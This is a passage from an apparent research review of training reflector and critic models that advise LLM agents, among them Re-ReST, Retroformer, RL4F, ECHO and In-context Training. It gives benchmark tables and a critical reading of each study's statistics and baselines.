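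In the main GSM8K experiment, GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters wrote a Python program for each problem and solved 8.6% of them. A corrector of the same size raised this to 21.3% by rewriting every program once, and to 24.2% when an oracle let it rewrite only the wrong ones. These results imply that the corrector fixed 17% of the wrong programs and broke 35% of the right ones. At those rates, rewriting every program lowers the score if the first model already solves more than about a third of the problems. The same corrector also raised a GPT-3 model from 36.8% to 45.0%, again with an oracle limiting it to the wrong programs. With rates like those on GPT-Neo, rewriting every program would have lowered the GPT-3 model's score.

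Welleck and colleagues compare the corrected programs with the first model's own output. They do not test whether fine-tuning the first model on the successful programs in the pool would have helped just as much, which it might have. Re-ReST includes that comparison, since its baseline is an agent trained on its own successes.

### How much the agent improves

The table compares the agent before training, after self-training, and after Re-ReST. In GQA, the last row, the agent answers questions about images by writing code that calls vision tools.

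| Benchmark and agent | Training tasks solved by agent alone | Solved with reflector | Score before training | After self-training | After Re-ReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B | 37.1% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-2-7B | 11.2% | 48.0% | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |
| MBPP, CodeLlama-13B | 66.9% | 77.3% | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| GQA, CodeLlama-13B | 44.7% | 55.7% | 40.9% | 41.9% | 42.6% |

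Self-training without the reflector produces most of the improvement in every row. The reflector accounts for a third of the total gain on ALFWorld and less than a quarter on HotpotQA and MBPP.

The best evidence that the reflector helps comes from ALFWorld. The agent solved 69 of 134 tasks, up from about 50, and this gain is more than twice its standard error. The reflector probably helped because the agent alone had solved only 11% of the training tasks, which left it little to learn from, and the reflector more than quadrupled that share. On MBPP, by contrast, the agent had already solved two thirds of the training problems.

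The 2-point gain on HotpotQA is ten of the 500 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Two further experiments found gains of similar size. With Llama-3-8B, Re-ReST scored 36.8% and self-training 34.4%. With Llama-2-13B, Re-ReST scored 35.8% and self-training 34.2% when both methods began with 500 trajectories from GPT-4. These results make luck a less likely explanation, but Dou and colleagues don't report significance tests or the spread across training runs.

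The Re-ReST paper also tested whether the agent could do as well without a reflector if it made more attempts. Re-ReST uses at most six attempts per task, three by the agent and three by the reflector, so the paper compared it with self-training on one to six attempts by the agent alone. More attempts solved more training tasks, but the trained agent's score soon levelled off. Even with six attempts, the number of solved tasks and the score stayed below those of Re-ReST. The six-attempt comparison is fair in the number of attempts, but it leaves out the work of fine-tuning the reflector and collecting its training pairs. The reflector also received the failed attempt and the feedback, which the resampling agent did not.

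Later work on coding agents helps explain why each extra attempt helps less. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected five independent attempts at each of 300 GitHub issues. One attempt per issue solved 58.4 issues on average. A second added 13.1, and the fifth added only 3.4. Failed attempts at the same issue tended to change the same files, with an average overlap of 0.84, where 1 means identical sets. An agent that starts afresh often goes wrong in the same place, while a reflector that has read the failed attempt at least has information that could direct the next attempt elsewhere.

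Re-ReST discards failed attempts once the reflector has repaired them, but these attempts can also serve as the rejected examples in DPO pairs. Adding DPO raised the Re-ReST score on HotpotQA from 29.6% to 31.0% but did not change the MBPP score of 56.4%.

### What does training the reflector add?

Dou and colleagues measured this gain only on HotpotQA, where they replaced the trained reflector with an untrained one and kept the rest of the method the same.

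| Source of the agent's training data | Training questions solved | Agent's test score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 37.1% | 27.6% |
| Agent and untrained reflector | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Agent and trained reflector | 50.8% | 29.6% |

The agent alone left 62.9% of the 5,000 training questions unsolved. The untrained reflector solved about 10% of those and the trained one 22%, so training roughly doubled the reflector's success at repair. With about 355 more solved questions to train on, the agent got only four more of the 500 test questions right, a difference well within chance. The appendix has no further ablation that would settle whether the agent benefits, and there is no such comparison for ALFWorld, where the reflector helped most.

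Solving more training tasks does not reliably produce a better agent, as the SWE-Trail experiments also show. One method of collecting attempts paused the agent once during an attempt, tried two possible next actions for a few steps, and continued with the better one. It produced 329 successful attempts out of 1,500, compared with 292 from independent sampling, but a model trained on its attempts gained only 0.11 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 0.73 on SWE-bench Pro, two harder benchmarks related to SWE-bench. When the method used records of earlier attempts to choose where to pause, it produced just 16 more successes, but the trained model gained a further 2.22 and 0.87 points. These further gains could be noise, since their 95% intervals include zero. Li and colleagues also trained on the failed attempts, so their results apply less directly to a method like Re-ReST that keeps only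 successes.

Other researchers have trained critics that advise the agent while it gathers its training data. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, fine-tuned a critic on 76,321 critiques of mathematical solutions, which GPT-4o had written with hints about the errors. They had another model revise its solution ten times after reading each critique, and kept the critique only if more than 30% of the revisions were correct. The critic then helps the agent during self-training, with extra attempts on hard problems. This is meant to keep easy problems from gradually crowding hard ones out of the data, a known fault of self-training. Xi and colleagues report more varied solutions and a stronger agent, especially on hard problems. However, some of the critic's skill comes from GPT-4o, whereas Re-ReST uses no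 stronger model in its main experiments.

The clearest evidence for training the critic comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*. In their method, ECHO, the agent attempts a task and the environment scores the attempt. A separate critic reads both and writes eight critiques, and the agent makes a new attempt in response to each. GRPO then trains the agent on its new attempts and the critic on the improvement that each critique brought about. If the score rises from s₀ to s₁, the critic's reward is

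ln((1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁))

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, because the last few faults are the hardest to find. When the reward was just the difference in scores, the result on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 90.0 to 86.7.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. SciWorld is a simulated science laboratory, and DeepSearch has questions that need several rounds of searching.

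| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without a critic | 82.37 | 87.50 | 79.14 | 33.25 | 70.6 |
| ECHO with a frozen critic | 83.60 | 85.75 | 68.58 | 40.25 | 69.5 |
| ECHO with a trained critic | 90.03 | 91.25 | 82.88 | 47.25 | 77.9 |

The critic starts from the same model as the agent, so a frozen critic appears to be an untrained one. On average, training with the frozen critic gave slightly worse results than training with no critic, and on SciWorld the score fell by more than 10 points. The trained critic added 7 points. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 74.1 with no critic, 73.0 with a frozen critic and 79.0 with a trained one. Extra attempts account for little of the gain. When the agent made eight new attempts without a critique, its average reward rose by less than 1 point on WebShop and SciWorld,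 compared with 2.8 to 7.5 points with critiques.

Li and colleagues attribute the frozen critic's poor results to its advice becoming outdated as the agent learns and makes different mistakes. They show that the mistakes do change, but the critic was never trained, so its advice may have been poor from the start. Testing a critic that was trained early and then frozen would separate the two explanations.

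ECHO's gain from training its critic is much larger than the 0.8 points in Re-ReST. A notable difference is that Re-ReST trains its reflector once to imitate correct attempts, while ECHO keeps rewarding its critic for how much the agent improves. But the methods differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the larger gain.

### Advice that the trained agent will not have

When an agent succeeds on a retry with advice, its reasoning may depend on that advice, which will be missing after training. Re-ReST mostly avoids this problem. SWE-Trail tested it with a setup adapted from an earlier method, SWE-Exp. The agent read a message drawn from five earlier attempts at the same issue, and the message stayed in the training text. The resulting model scored lower than one trained on independent attempts, by 1.33 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 2.78 points on SWE-bench Pro. Deleting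 the message before training leaves decisions in the text that make sense only with the message. Doing so raised the SWE-bench Pro score but lowered the SWE-bench Multilingual score.

Several methods deal with this by changing the training text. *R³L* (2026), in which one model both acts and reflects, keeps the failed attempt up to the turn where it went wrong, adds the successful continuation from a guided retry, and removes the guidance. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a teacher that sees the reference answer criticises a wrong solution, and the student then rewrites it, so the student writes all of the training text. In *Agent-RLVR* (2025), coding agents retry failed issues with guidance, and each success forms a DPO pair with an unguided failure on the same issue.

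The opposite approach is to teach the agent to reflect. In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025), when the agent makes an error, a stronger model writes, in the first person, what went wrong and what to do instead. If the trajectory then succeeds, it becomes training data with the error and the reflection left in. This teaches the agent to recover from mistakes, whereas Re-ReST only shows it successful attempts.

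Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, measured how much such explanations add. An untrained expert model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed each step of a student agent's attempts and wrote a critique and a corrected action for every wrong step. One group of students trained on the corrected actions alone, with the mistakes removed. The other group's training text kept each mistake, followed by a message marking it as wrong, and the students learned to produce the critique and then the correction. After training, both groups worked without critiques.

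The critiques added 8.4 points on average across four students and two benchmarks, WebShop and a set of customer-service conversations. Without one gain of 27 points, the average is 5.6. Students that learned only the critiques did better in all eight cases than students that saw the same mistakes and learned only the corrections. By contrast, three smaller students trained to imitate the expert's own WebShop trajectories scored lower than before training, because they kept searching for products until they ran out of turns.

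Much of the expert's usefulness came from seeing the reference actions and the grading criteria. When Zeng and colleagues withheld these, the three smaller students' scores on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. With that information, Gemma 4 31B even raised its own score on the same tasks from 65.1% to 69.4% by criticising its own attempts. An untrained reflector that can see the answers can therefore produce good training data, so a comparison between trained and untrained reflectors has to give both the same information.

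*RMSWeb* (2026) uses reflection to improve a strong model's demonstrations before a smaller agent learns from them. GPT-5.1 attempts web tasks, and a summary of its failures guides its next attempts. This is meant to produce more successes and remove detours from them, since the smaller agent would learn the detours too.

### Voting when there is no verdict

Re-ReST normally drops the reflector after training, but Dou and colleagues also tried keeping it on HotpotQA, without giving it any feedback. The self-trained agent answered each question three times, the reflector rewrote all three attempts, right or wrong, and a majority vote over the six answers determined the final answer.

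| Method on HotpotQA | Score |
|---|---|
| One attempt by the agent | 27.6% |
| Vote over six attempts by the agent | 30.8% |
| Vote over three attempts and three rewrites | 32.0% |
| Three attempts and three rewrites, with an oracle | 36.8% |

Voting over the agent's own attempts provides 3.2 points of the improvement, and replacing three of those attempts with rewrites adds another 1.2 points, or six questions. If the reflector spoils a right answer, that answer can still win the vote if the other attempts agree on it. The reflector might also help by making the six answers more varied, and this experiment can't separate that effect from its skill at repairing answers.

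With an oracle, the score was another 4.8 points higher, so a good judge of which answer to keep would add four times as much here as the rewrites did. Some of that gain comes from having six chances to be right. Dou and colleagues give no oracle score for six ordinary attempts, so it isn't clear how many of the additional right answers came from the reflector.

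## Can a reflector learn to give advice that makes the next attempt succeed?

A reflector that gives advice is harder to train than one that rewrites attempts, as Re-ReST's does, because there is no reference text for good advice. Reinforcement learning doesn't need reference text, because it rewards the reflector when the agent does better after reading its advice. The best-known system trained this way, Retroformer, raised a GPT-3 agent's success rate on ALFWorld to 100%, compared with 84% for untrained reflections. Its advantage was only 4 points on HotpotQA and 1 point on web shopping, and differences that small could be due to chance.

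### A small critic for a fixed GPT-3

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trains a critic with 770 million parameters to advise GPT-3, which is more than 200 times its size and whose weights stay fixed. GPT-3 answers first, the critic reads the task and the answer and writes a short criticism, and GPT-3 revises. The critic first learns to imitate example criticisms. It is then trained with PPO, using as its reward a program's score of GPT-3's revised answer against a reference answer. In use, the critic has neither the reference answer nor any environment feedback, so it must judge from the task and the answer alone whether the answer needs changing.

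The critic was tested on three tasks: planning everyday activities, summarising a text with a question in mind, and sorting 3 to 12 words alphabetically. For sorting, the reward is

1 − (number of word edits needed to correct the list) / (length of the longer list)

If GPT-3 leaves one word out of a four-word list, the list scores 0.75. The advice scores 1 if it makes GPT-3 restore the word and 0.75 if it changes nothing.

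The table compares four sources of advice. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with the reference.

| Advice to GPT-3 | Plans, ROUGE-1 | Summaries, ROUGE-1 | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Improve the answer." | 15.8 | 54.3 | 65.9% |
| Critic trained by imitation only | 19.4 | 53.2 | 38.9% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 22.1 | 55.1 | 66.1% |
| Reference criticism | 40.7 | 58.3 | 75.9% |

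Reinforcement learning improved the critic on all three tasks. On plans, it added 2.7 points to the score from imitation alone, more than the variation across five runs. The last row shows that GPT-3 could have improved much more with better advice.

On sorting, reinforcement learning mostly undid damage from the first stage of training, imitation. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the 1,000 test lists correctly before any revision. Imitation training used artificial errors unlike GPT-3's own, and the resulting critic often reported errors that did not exist. In one case, GPT-3 had sorted twelve words correctly, but the critic wrote that "melted" was in the wrong place, and GPT-3 moved it. Revision with this critic lowered the score to 38.9%, so it must have broken at least 248 correct lists. After reinforcement learning, the critic wrote that the same list was correctly sorted. GPT-3's final score with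 the retrained critic was only two lists better than with a fixed instruction to improve the answer. Criticisms that GPT-3 wrote for itself, in the style of Self-Refine, lowered the score to 21.6%.

Good advice may not be enough, because the agent can misapply it. In one example, GPT-3's plan for riding a bus went straight from locking the front door to riding the bus. The trained critic pointed out that you have to be at the bus stop first. GPT-3 then added "walk to the bus stop", but put it after the ride. A critic rewarded based on the final answer gets little credit for advice that the agent misapplies, so it has to learn what advice this particular agent can use.

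### Retroformer: the frozen agent as part of the environment

*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke et al., 2023) applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps and can try again. It uses the same loop as Reflexion, but the reflections come from LongChat, a 7-billion-parameter model that Yao and colleagues trained to write them. The agent is GPT-3 or GPT-4, which they could use only through an online service and could not train.

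In reinforcement learning, a model takes an action and the environment responds with a new situation and perhaps a reward. Yao and colleagues treat the reflector as the only learner. Its action is to write a reflection, and everything after that is part of the environment, including GPT-3 reading the reflection, searching Wikipedia and answering. The training algorithm needs only the final score, so it works without access to GPT-3's weights. This setup also reduces the reflector's problem to one action and one reward, even if the agent takes thirty actions.

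That reward is the change in the agent's score from one attempt to the next:

r(x, y) = G_next − G_last

Here x is the record of the failed attempt and its outcome, y is the reflection, and G is the return, the total reward the agent collects in an attempt.

The paper's main example is a HotpotQA question about which Teen Titans spinoff series a Canadian-American actress has worked on. She is identified only as the voice of Juliet Starling, the heroine of the video game *Lollipop Chainsaw*. The agent finds that she is Tara Strong and answers "Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go!". The correct answer is only "Teen Titans Go", since *Teen Titans* is the original series.

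During training, HotpotQA answers earn partial credit through the F1 score. Precision is the share of words in the agent's answer that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference words that the agent found. Without the "and", which the scoring ignores, the agent's answer has five words, of which three match. Precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/3, so

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.75

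The reward for the reflection then depends on the agent's next answer.

| Next answer | F1 | Reward for the reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Teen Titans Go! | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| Teen Titans | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Teen Titans and Teen Titans Go! | 0.75 | 0 |
| No answer | 0 | −0.75 |

Partial credit lets the reflector learn from attempts that are nearly right, but it can also reward mistakes. In the second row, the agent drops the correct series and keeps the wrong one, yet the reflection still earns a small positive reward.

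Subtracting the last score has less effect than one might expect from the formula. On ALFWorld, an attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reflector writes only after a failure, so G_last is always 0 and the reward is just the next attempt's score. When two reflections respond to the same failed attempt, subtracting the same number from both scores cannot change which is better. The subtraction is mainly useful for deciding whether a reflection helped at all.

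### From rewards to a trained reflector

Yao and colleagues collected their training data before any training. They had the agent attempt 3,000 HotpotQA training questions several times, with reflections between attempts. This produced 3,383 reflections, each with a reward. About a third of them (1,084) raised the agent's score. They also collected 523 reflections from ALFWorld and 267 from WebShop, the simulated online shop.

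LongChat first learned to imitate the reflections with positive rewards. Yao and colleagues then trained a separate reward model on pairs of reflections about the same failure. They ran the agent once with each reflection and labeled the one that led to the higher score as better. The reward model learned to predict these labels from the text alone, so the last training stage could score new reflections without running the agent again.

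In that stage, PPO trains the reflector to maximise the average of

r_θ(x, y) − β log [p_new(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)]

The first term is the reward model's score for reflection y. In the second term, p_new is the reflector's current probability of producing y, p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. If a reflection has become twice as likely, the penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β. The log ratio averaged over reflections is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the reflector from learning to produce odd text that the reward model happens to score highly.

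Yao and colleagues kept LongChat's own weights fixed and trained only the added parameters, which numbered either 0.53 or 2.25 million.

### Trained and untrained advice on the same failure

For the Teen Titans question, an untrained model wrote that its thinking had been strong but its execution flawed. It then recommended looking up *Lollipop Chainsaw*, finding the actress and checking her roles, which is almost exactly what the agent had just done. An agent that follows this plan will likely reach the same wrong answer. The text also continued into an unrelated question about a novel and its film adaptation.

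The trained reflector wrote that the agent had failed to find the spinoff series that Tara Strong worked on, and should have searched for her name together with "Teen Titans" or "Teen Titans Go!". This advice is better because it directs the agent back to the part of the question it had lost track of and builds on what the agent already knows. The diagnosis is still incomplete, because it doesn't mention that the agent's answer included one series too many.

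Yao and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often the advice improves this much. They also found that the trained model tended to write a diagnosis and then a separate plan, though nobody had trained it to use that format. On ALFWorld, its reflections mostly summarised the failed plan and pointed out where that plan departed from the task.

### Results after one retry and after four

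The next table gives the results for the GPT-3 agent. The Retroformer figures are for the version with 2.25 million trained parameters.

| Benchmark | Agent alone | Reflexion, 1 retry | Retroformer, 1 retry | Reflexion, 4 retries | Retroformer, 4 retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 34% | 42% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| ALFWorld | 62.7% | 76.9% | 97.8% | 84.3% | 100% |
| WebShop | 33% | 35% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

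Most of the improvement over the agent alone comes from Reflexion, the untrained loop, which accounts for 16 of the 20 points gained on HotpotQA and about 22 of the 37 on ALFWorld.

Trained reflections had their largest effect on the first retry. On ALFWorld, the agent alone failed 50 of the 134 tasks. One retry with an untrained reflection fixed 19 of those failures (38%), while one retry with a trained reflection fixed 47 (94%). On HotpotQA, the first retry fixed 8 of 66 failures with Reflexion (untrained) and 14 with Retroformer (trained). Reflexion caught up somewhat on HotpotQA over further retries, so part of the benefit of training there was that the agent succeeded in fewer attempts.

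The pattern was the same with GPT-4 as the agent. After four retries, Retroformer scored 54% on HotpotQA, 100% on ALFWorld, and 46% on WebShop, compared with 52%, 85.1%, and 44% for Reflexion.

### Why web shopping gained so little

In WebShop, the agent receives a request for a product, such as a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, priced under $50. It has to search a shop's catalogue, choose a product and its options, and buy it. Shinn and colleagues had already tried Reflexion on 100 of these tasks. They stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helpful.

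They attribute the difference to what the agent can learn from a failed attempt. In ALFWorld, the observations list the objects and places the agent can use. If the agent finds the lamp on desk 1 during a failed attempt, a reflection can pass that on, because the lamp will be there next time. A shopping agent has to think of a search query that brings up the right product, and the shop's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly. HotpotQA also requires searching, but imprecise queries work better on Wikipedia.

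A failed purchase also gives the reflector little information. WebShop scores a purchase on how many of the requested attributes and options the product has and whether its price is within budget, then lowers the score if it is the wrong kind of product. The score does not show which property is missing or which query would find a better product. One reflection in the Retroformer paper tells the agent only that it went over budget and that the first search results were not good.

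Yao and colleagues conclude that written feedback is probably not the best method for WebShop. Their experiment can't fully support that, because WebShop also had the least training data, with less than a tenth as many reflections as HotpotQA. ECHO, which trains the agent alongside its critic, later scored more than 6 points higher on WebShop with a trained critic than with a frozen one. Criticism can therefore be useful for web shopping, at least while the agent is also learning.

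### How fair is the comparison with Reflexion?

Small test sets weaken the evidence from two of the three benchmarks. HotpotQA and WebShop had 100 tasks each, so Retroformer's lead over Reflexion after four retries was four questions on HotpotQA and one purchase on WebShop. In the case most favourable to Retroformer, it solved every HotpotQA question that Reflexion solved and four more. Even then, if the methods were equally good, all four differences would favour the same method one time in eight. On ALFWorld, Retroformer solved every task, including 21 that Reflexion failed. If the methods were equally good, all 21 differences would favour the same method about one time in a million.

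Both methods rely on oracle feedback on HotpotQA. This doesn't bias the comparison between them, but the scores don't predict how either would do on questions without an answer key.

At each retry, Retroformer's reflector writes several reflections and the reward model picks the one with the highest predicted score, a step that Yao and colleagues do not describe for Reflexion. Part of the gain may therefore come from this selection, and a reward model might have improved an untrained reflector in the same way. The selection is still a product of training on environment feedback, but it adds computation at every retry. The results don't show how much of the gain came from selection and how much from training the reflector.

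The two methods also used different models to write the reflections, at least on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues attribute the 50% result to a system in which GPT-3, a much larger model than LongChat, wrote the reflections without being trained to. In one respect this makes Retroformer's result more impressive, since a small trained reflector did at least as well as a large untrained one. But because the models differ, the 4-point difference does not measure the effect of training. Measuring that would require LongChat's score as a reflector before training, which the paper does not give. The paper also does not state which model wrote Reflexion's reflections on ALFWorld and WebShop.

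The untrained baseline may also have been weak. With the same GPT-3 model as the agent, Shinn and colleagues reported that accuracy on 100 HotpotQA questions rose from 30% on the first attempt to 55%, slightly above Retroformer's 54%. They let the agent continue until it had failed a question three times in a row, so the number of attempts differed. On ALFWorld, their agent solved 130 of 134 tasks in up to 12 trials, whereas Retroformer solved all 134 with at most three retries. An agent with untrained reflections can thus eventually solve nearly all of ALFWorld, and the clearest benefit of training is that the agent needs far fewer attempts.

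### One noisy number for each reflection

The return difference gives a whole reflection a single score, which also depends on what the agent happens to do next. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time with a good reflection and 40% of the time with a poor one. If it tries each once, the good reflection scores higher 36% of the time, the poor one scores higher 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. Nearly a third of the untied pairs therefore train the reward model to prefer the worse reflection. Yao and colleagues reduced this noise by having the agent always choose its most likely next word, so that differences in score came mostly from the reflections.

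*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the reward for needing two full attempts to produce one training signal. This slightly overstates the problem, because in a series of retries the attempt that follows one reflection is also the attempt that precedes the next. The paper's own method keeps the reflector fixed and trains the agent, using advice on every step. It measures how much the advice changes the probability of each action, so a 30-step attempt gives 30 signals.

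In the paper's simulations, the average squared error in estimating the return difference barely fell, from 0.28 with 1,000 attempts to 0.26 with a million. Error from random sampling should have shrunk about a thousandfold over that range, so the error must have some other source. These figures therefore do not show how many attempts Retroformer would need, although the paper takes them as evidence that it needs far more.

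A bigger problem on hard tasks is that the agent may fail after every reflection, which leaves the reflector nothing to learn from. Ge, Romeo and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SAMULE* that this kind of training suffers when it starts from poor reflections.

One version of Retroformer used a 3-billion-parameter reflector and replaced PPO with DPO, which needs less memory. It scored 44% on HotpotQA, about the same as the 43% with PPO. On harder planning tasks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, the results against Reflexion were mixed.

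| Benchmark | Without reflection | Reflexion | Retroformer with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 4.4% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Natural Plan, trips | 44.1% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 38.5% | 40.5% | 44.0% |

The trained reflector did better on two of the three benchmarks and worse on the other. One failure on TravelPlanner, where the agent has to plan a trip within a budget and other constraints, shows how its advice could go wrong. The agent's plan cost $2,064 against a budget of $1,900, and it booked one night in a flat with a two-night minimum. Most of the reflector's advice was about restaurant locations and meal times, which were not the problem. Its only advice on the budget was to spread the spending more evenly.

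### The same advisor before and after training

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests the same advisor with and without training, a comparison missing from the Retroformer results. In one experiment, the agent, GPT-4.1 mini, calculates a person's tax from a full set of filing instructions. A smaller advisor model comments on the attempt, and the agent then gives a final answer. GRPO training gives the advisor a reward of 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. At test time, neither model is told whether the first attempt was correct.

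The untrained advisor lowered the agent's score from 64.8% to 52.0%, while the trained one raised it to 76.8%. With no verdict to protect right answers, untrained advice did more harm than good, as Huang and colleagues found for untrained self-correction. An automatic search for a better fixed prompt, which could use the reward equally often, reached only 58.4%. The test set had just 25 tax problems, so the trained and untrained advisors differed by about six problems.

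Training this way is expensive because the agent must produce a new answer before each piece of advice can be rewarded. Asawa and colleagues calculate that training on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight samples per example on each pass, would take 32,000 calls to the agent and cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They therefore train the advisor with a cheap agent, then use it with a stronger one. The tax advisor raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, although it had never trained with that model.

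The advisor may have learned the tax rules that models tend to get wrong rather than a general skill at finding mistakes. Asawa and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that the agents had little knowledge of. In another experiment, the advisor gave advice on translating from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, before the agent had attempted anything. The advice raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the advisor supplied.

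## Can a reflector learn lessons that help on tasks the agent has not yet seen?

Retroformer advises an agent that will retry the task it has just failed. Many tasks come only once, so lessons from past attempts would be more useful if they helped on new tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained reflectors to draw such lessons. The trained reflectors beat untrained ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 6 percentage points. However, the scores are inflated because each comes from the best of ten prompts, chosen on the same tasks used for scoring. GEPA, which trains no reflector and tests its prompts on separate tasks, is a strong rival.

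### Why advice about one task may not help with the next

In the Reflexion example, the useful lesson was that the desk lamp stood on desk 1. Desk 1 may have no lamp in another house, but the lesson "Find the lamp before you pick up the object" would apply in both. A single failure gives a reflector little evidence about which details are common to that type of task and which are specific to this one house.

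*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compares revising an agent's instructions after a single attempt to training a neural network on one example at a time. A diagnosis based on one attempt mostly reflects the peculiarities of that attempt, so successive revisions can change the instructions in conflicting directions. The paper's remedy, also borrowed from ordinary machine learning, is to look at several attempts before changing anything.

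A reward based on retries doesn't favour the general lesson either. If the agent tries the same task again, the reflector earns at least as much reward for telling it where the lamp is as for giving it a rule that works in every house.

### Training a reflector to write a general prompt

Shalev and colleagues call their set-up In-context Training. The agent and the reflector both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the agent stays frozen. The reflector writes a new system prompt, the instructions the agent reads before every task.

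1. The agent attempts a batch of three or five tasks of the same type, once each, with a general starting prompt.
2. The reflector reads that prompt and the full record of every attempt, including whether it succeeded. It writes an analysis and an improved prompt.
3. The agent uses the improved prompt on a fresh batch of the same type, and the reflector revises the prompt again. A test run has ten such turns.

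To collect training data, Shalev and colleagues ran an untrained reflector through 128 shorter runs of four turns each. This gave 512 examples per reflector, each consisting of a prompt, the attempts made with it and the tasks themselves. In training, the reflector writes eight candidate prompts for an example, and the agent replays the same batch with each of them. A candidate's reward is the agent's average score,

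R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k

where k is the number of tasks in the batch and r₁ to r_k are the agent's rewards on them. On ALFWorld, a prompt that lets the agent solve two tasks out of three earns 0.67. GRPO then trains the reflector on these rewards.

A weakness of this reward is that the agent replays tasks the reflector has just read about, so a prompt that stated where the objects were would also score well. A larger batch makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. The reflector is instructed to write a prompt that will help on future tasks, but only the tests on new tasks can show whether it does.

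A reflector trained on heating tasks could memorise one good prompt for heating and repeat it without learning anything from the attempts, so Shalev and colleagues trained and tested reflectors on different types of task. In ALFWorld, the reflectors trained on placing, cleaning and heating objects and examining them under a lamp, and were tested on cooling an object (Cool and Place) and placing two objects (Pick Two). In MiniHack, a dungeon game on a small text grid, the reflectors trained on crossing a room and on eating, wielding and wearing items, and were tested on crossing a dark room and on reading, putting on or zapping an item. The training and test types are still closely related, since cooling something in a fridge takes much the same steps as heating it in a microwave.

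### Results on new types of task

The table gives average success rates over ten runs for each reflector, and over 40 runs for the initial prompt.

| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, batches of 3 | Trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | Trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Cool and Place | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld, Pick Two | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
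| MiniHack, Dark | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack, Read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack, PutOn | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack, Zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

On Cool and Place, most of the improvement needs no training. With batches of three, the untrained reflector accounted for 29 of the 36 points gained. But on Pick Two with batches of five, the untrained reflector gained less than 1 point, while the trained one gained 13.5.

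Scores varied widely between runs, so the results of the two reflectors often overlap. On Cool and Place with batches of three, each reflector's standard deviation was about 10 points, while their averages differed by 6.8 points, only 1.4 times the standard error of that difference. The evidence is stronger for Pick Two at both batch sizes and for Read and PutOn with batches of five, where the lead is more than 2.5 standard errors. Shalev and colleagues trained only one reflector for each benchmark and batch size, so the results don't show how much scores might vary if training were repeated.

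Training added 3.4 points on average with batches of three attempts and 8.5 with batches of five. Part of the larger gain comes from a weaker baseline, because the untrained reflector did worse with five attempts than with three on every type except Zap. Shalev and colleagues suggest that five long records may be too much for an untrained model of this size.

Zap is also the only type on which training hurt, lowering the score from 18.8% to 14.1% with batches of three. Shalev and colleagues point out that it is the hardest type and may need larger batches. If the agent solves one task in ten, a batch of three contains no success 73% of the time, and a batch of five 59%. But the untrained reflector faced the same difficulty, so this does not explain why the trained one did worse.

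Two of the prompts illustrate the lessons. On a Read task, the trained reflector wrote in the prompt that the agent had picked up an item and read it in the one successful attempt. On Cool and Place, it included advice to consider the fridge, which no training task had required for cooling. The rest of that advice is muddled because it treats the fridge partly as a place to find the object, not just to cool it.

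### The best of ten prompts

Shalev and colleagues score each of a run's ten prompts on a fixed set of held-out tasks, keep the best one, and report its score on those same tasks. Some of the ten will score well by luck, and choosing the highest score favours those prompts. The initial prompt's figure is a plain average with no such selection, so the gains over it in the table are too large for both reflectors.

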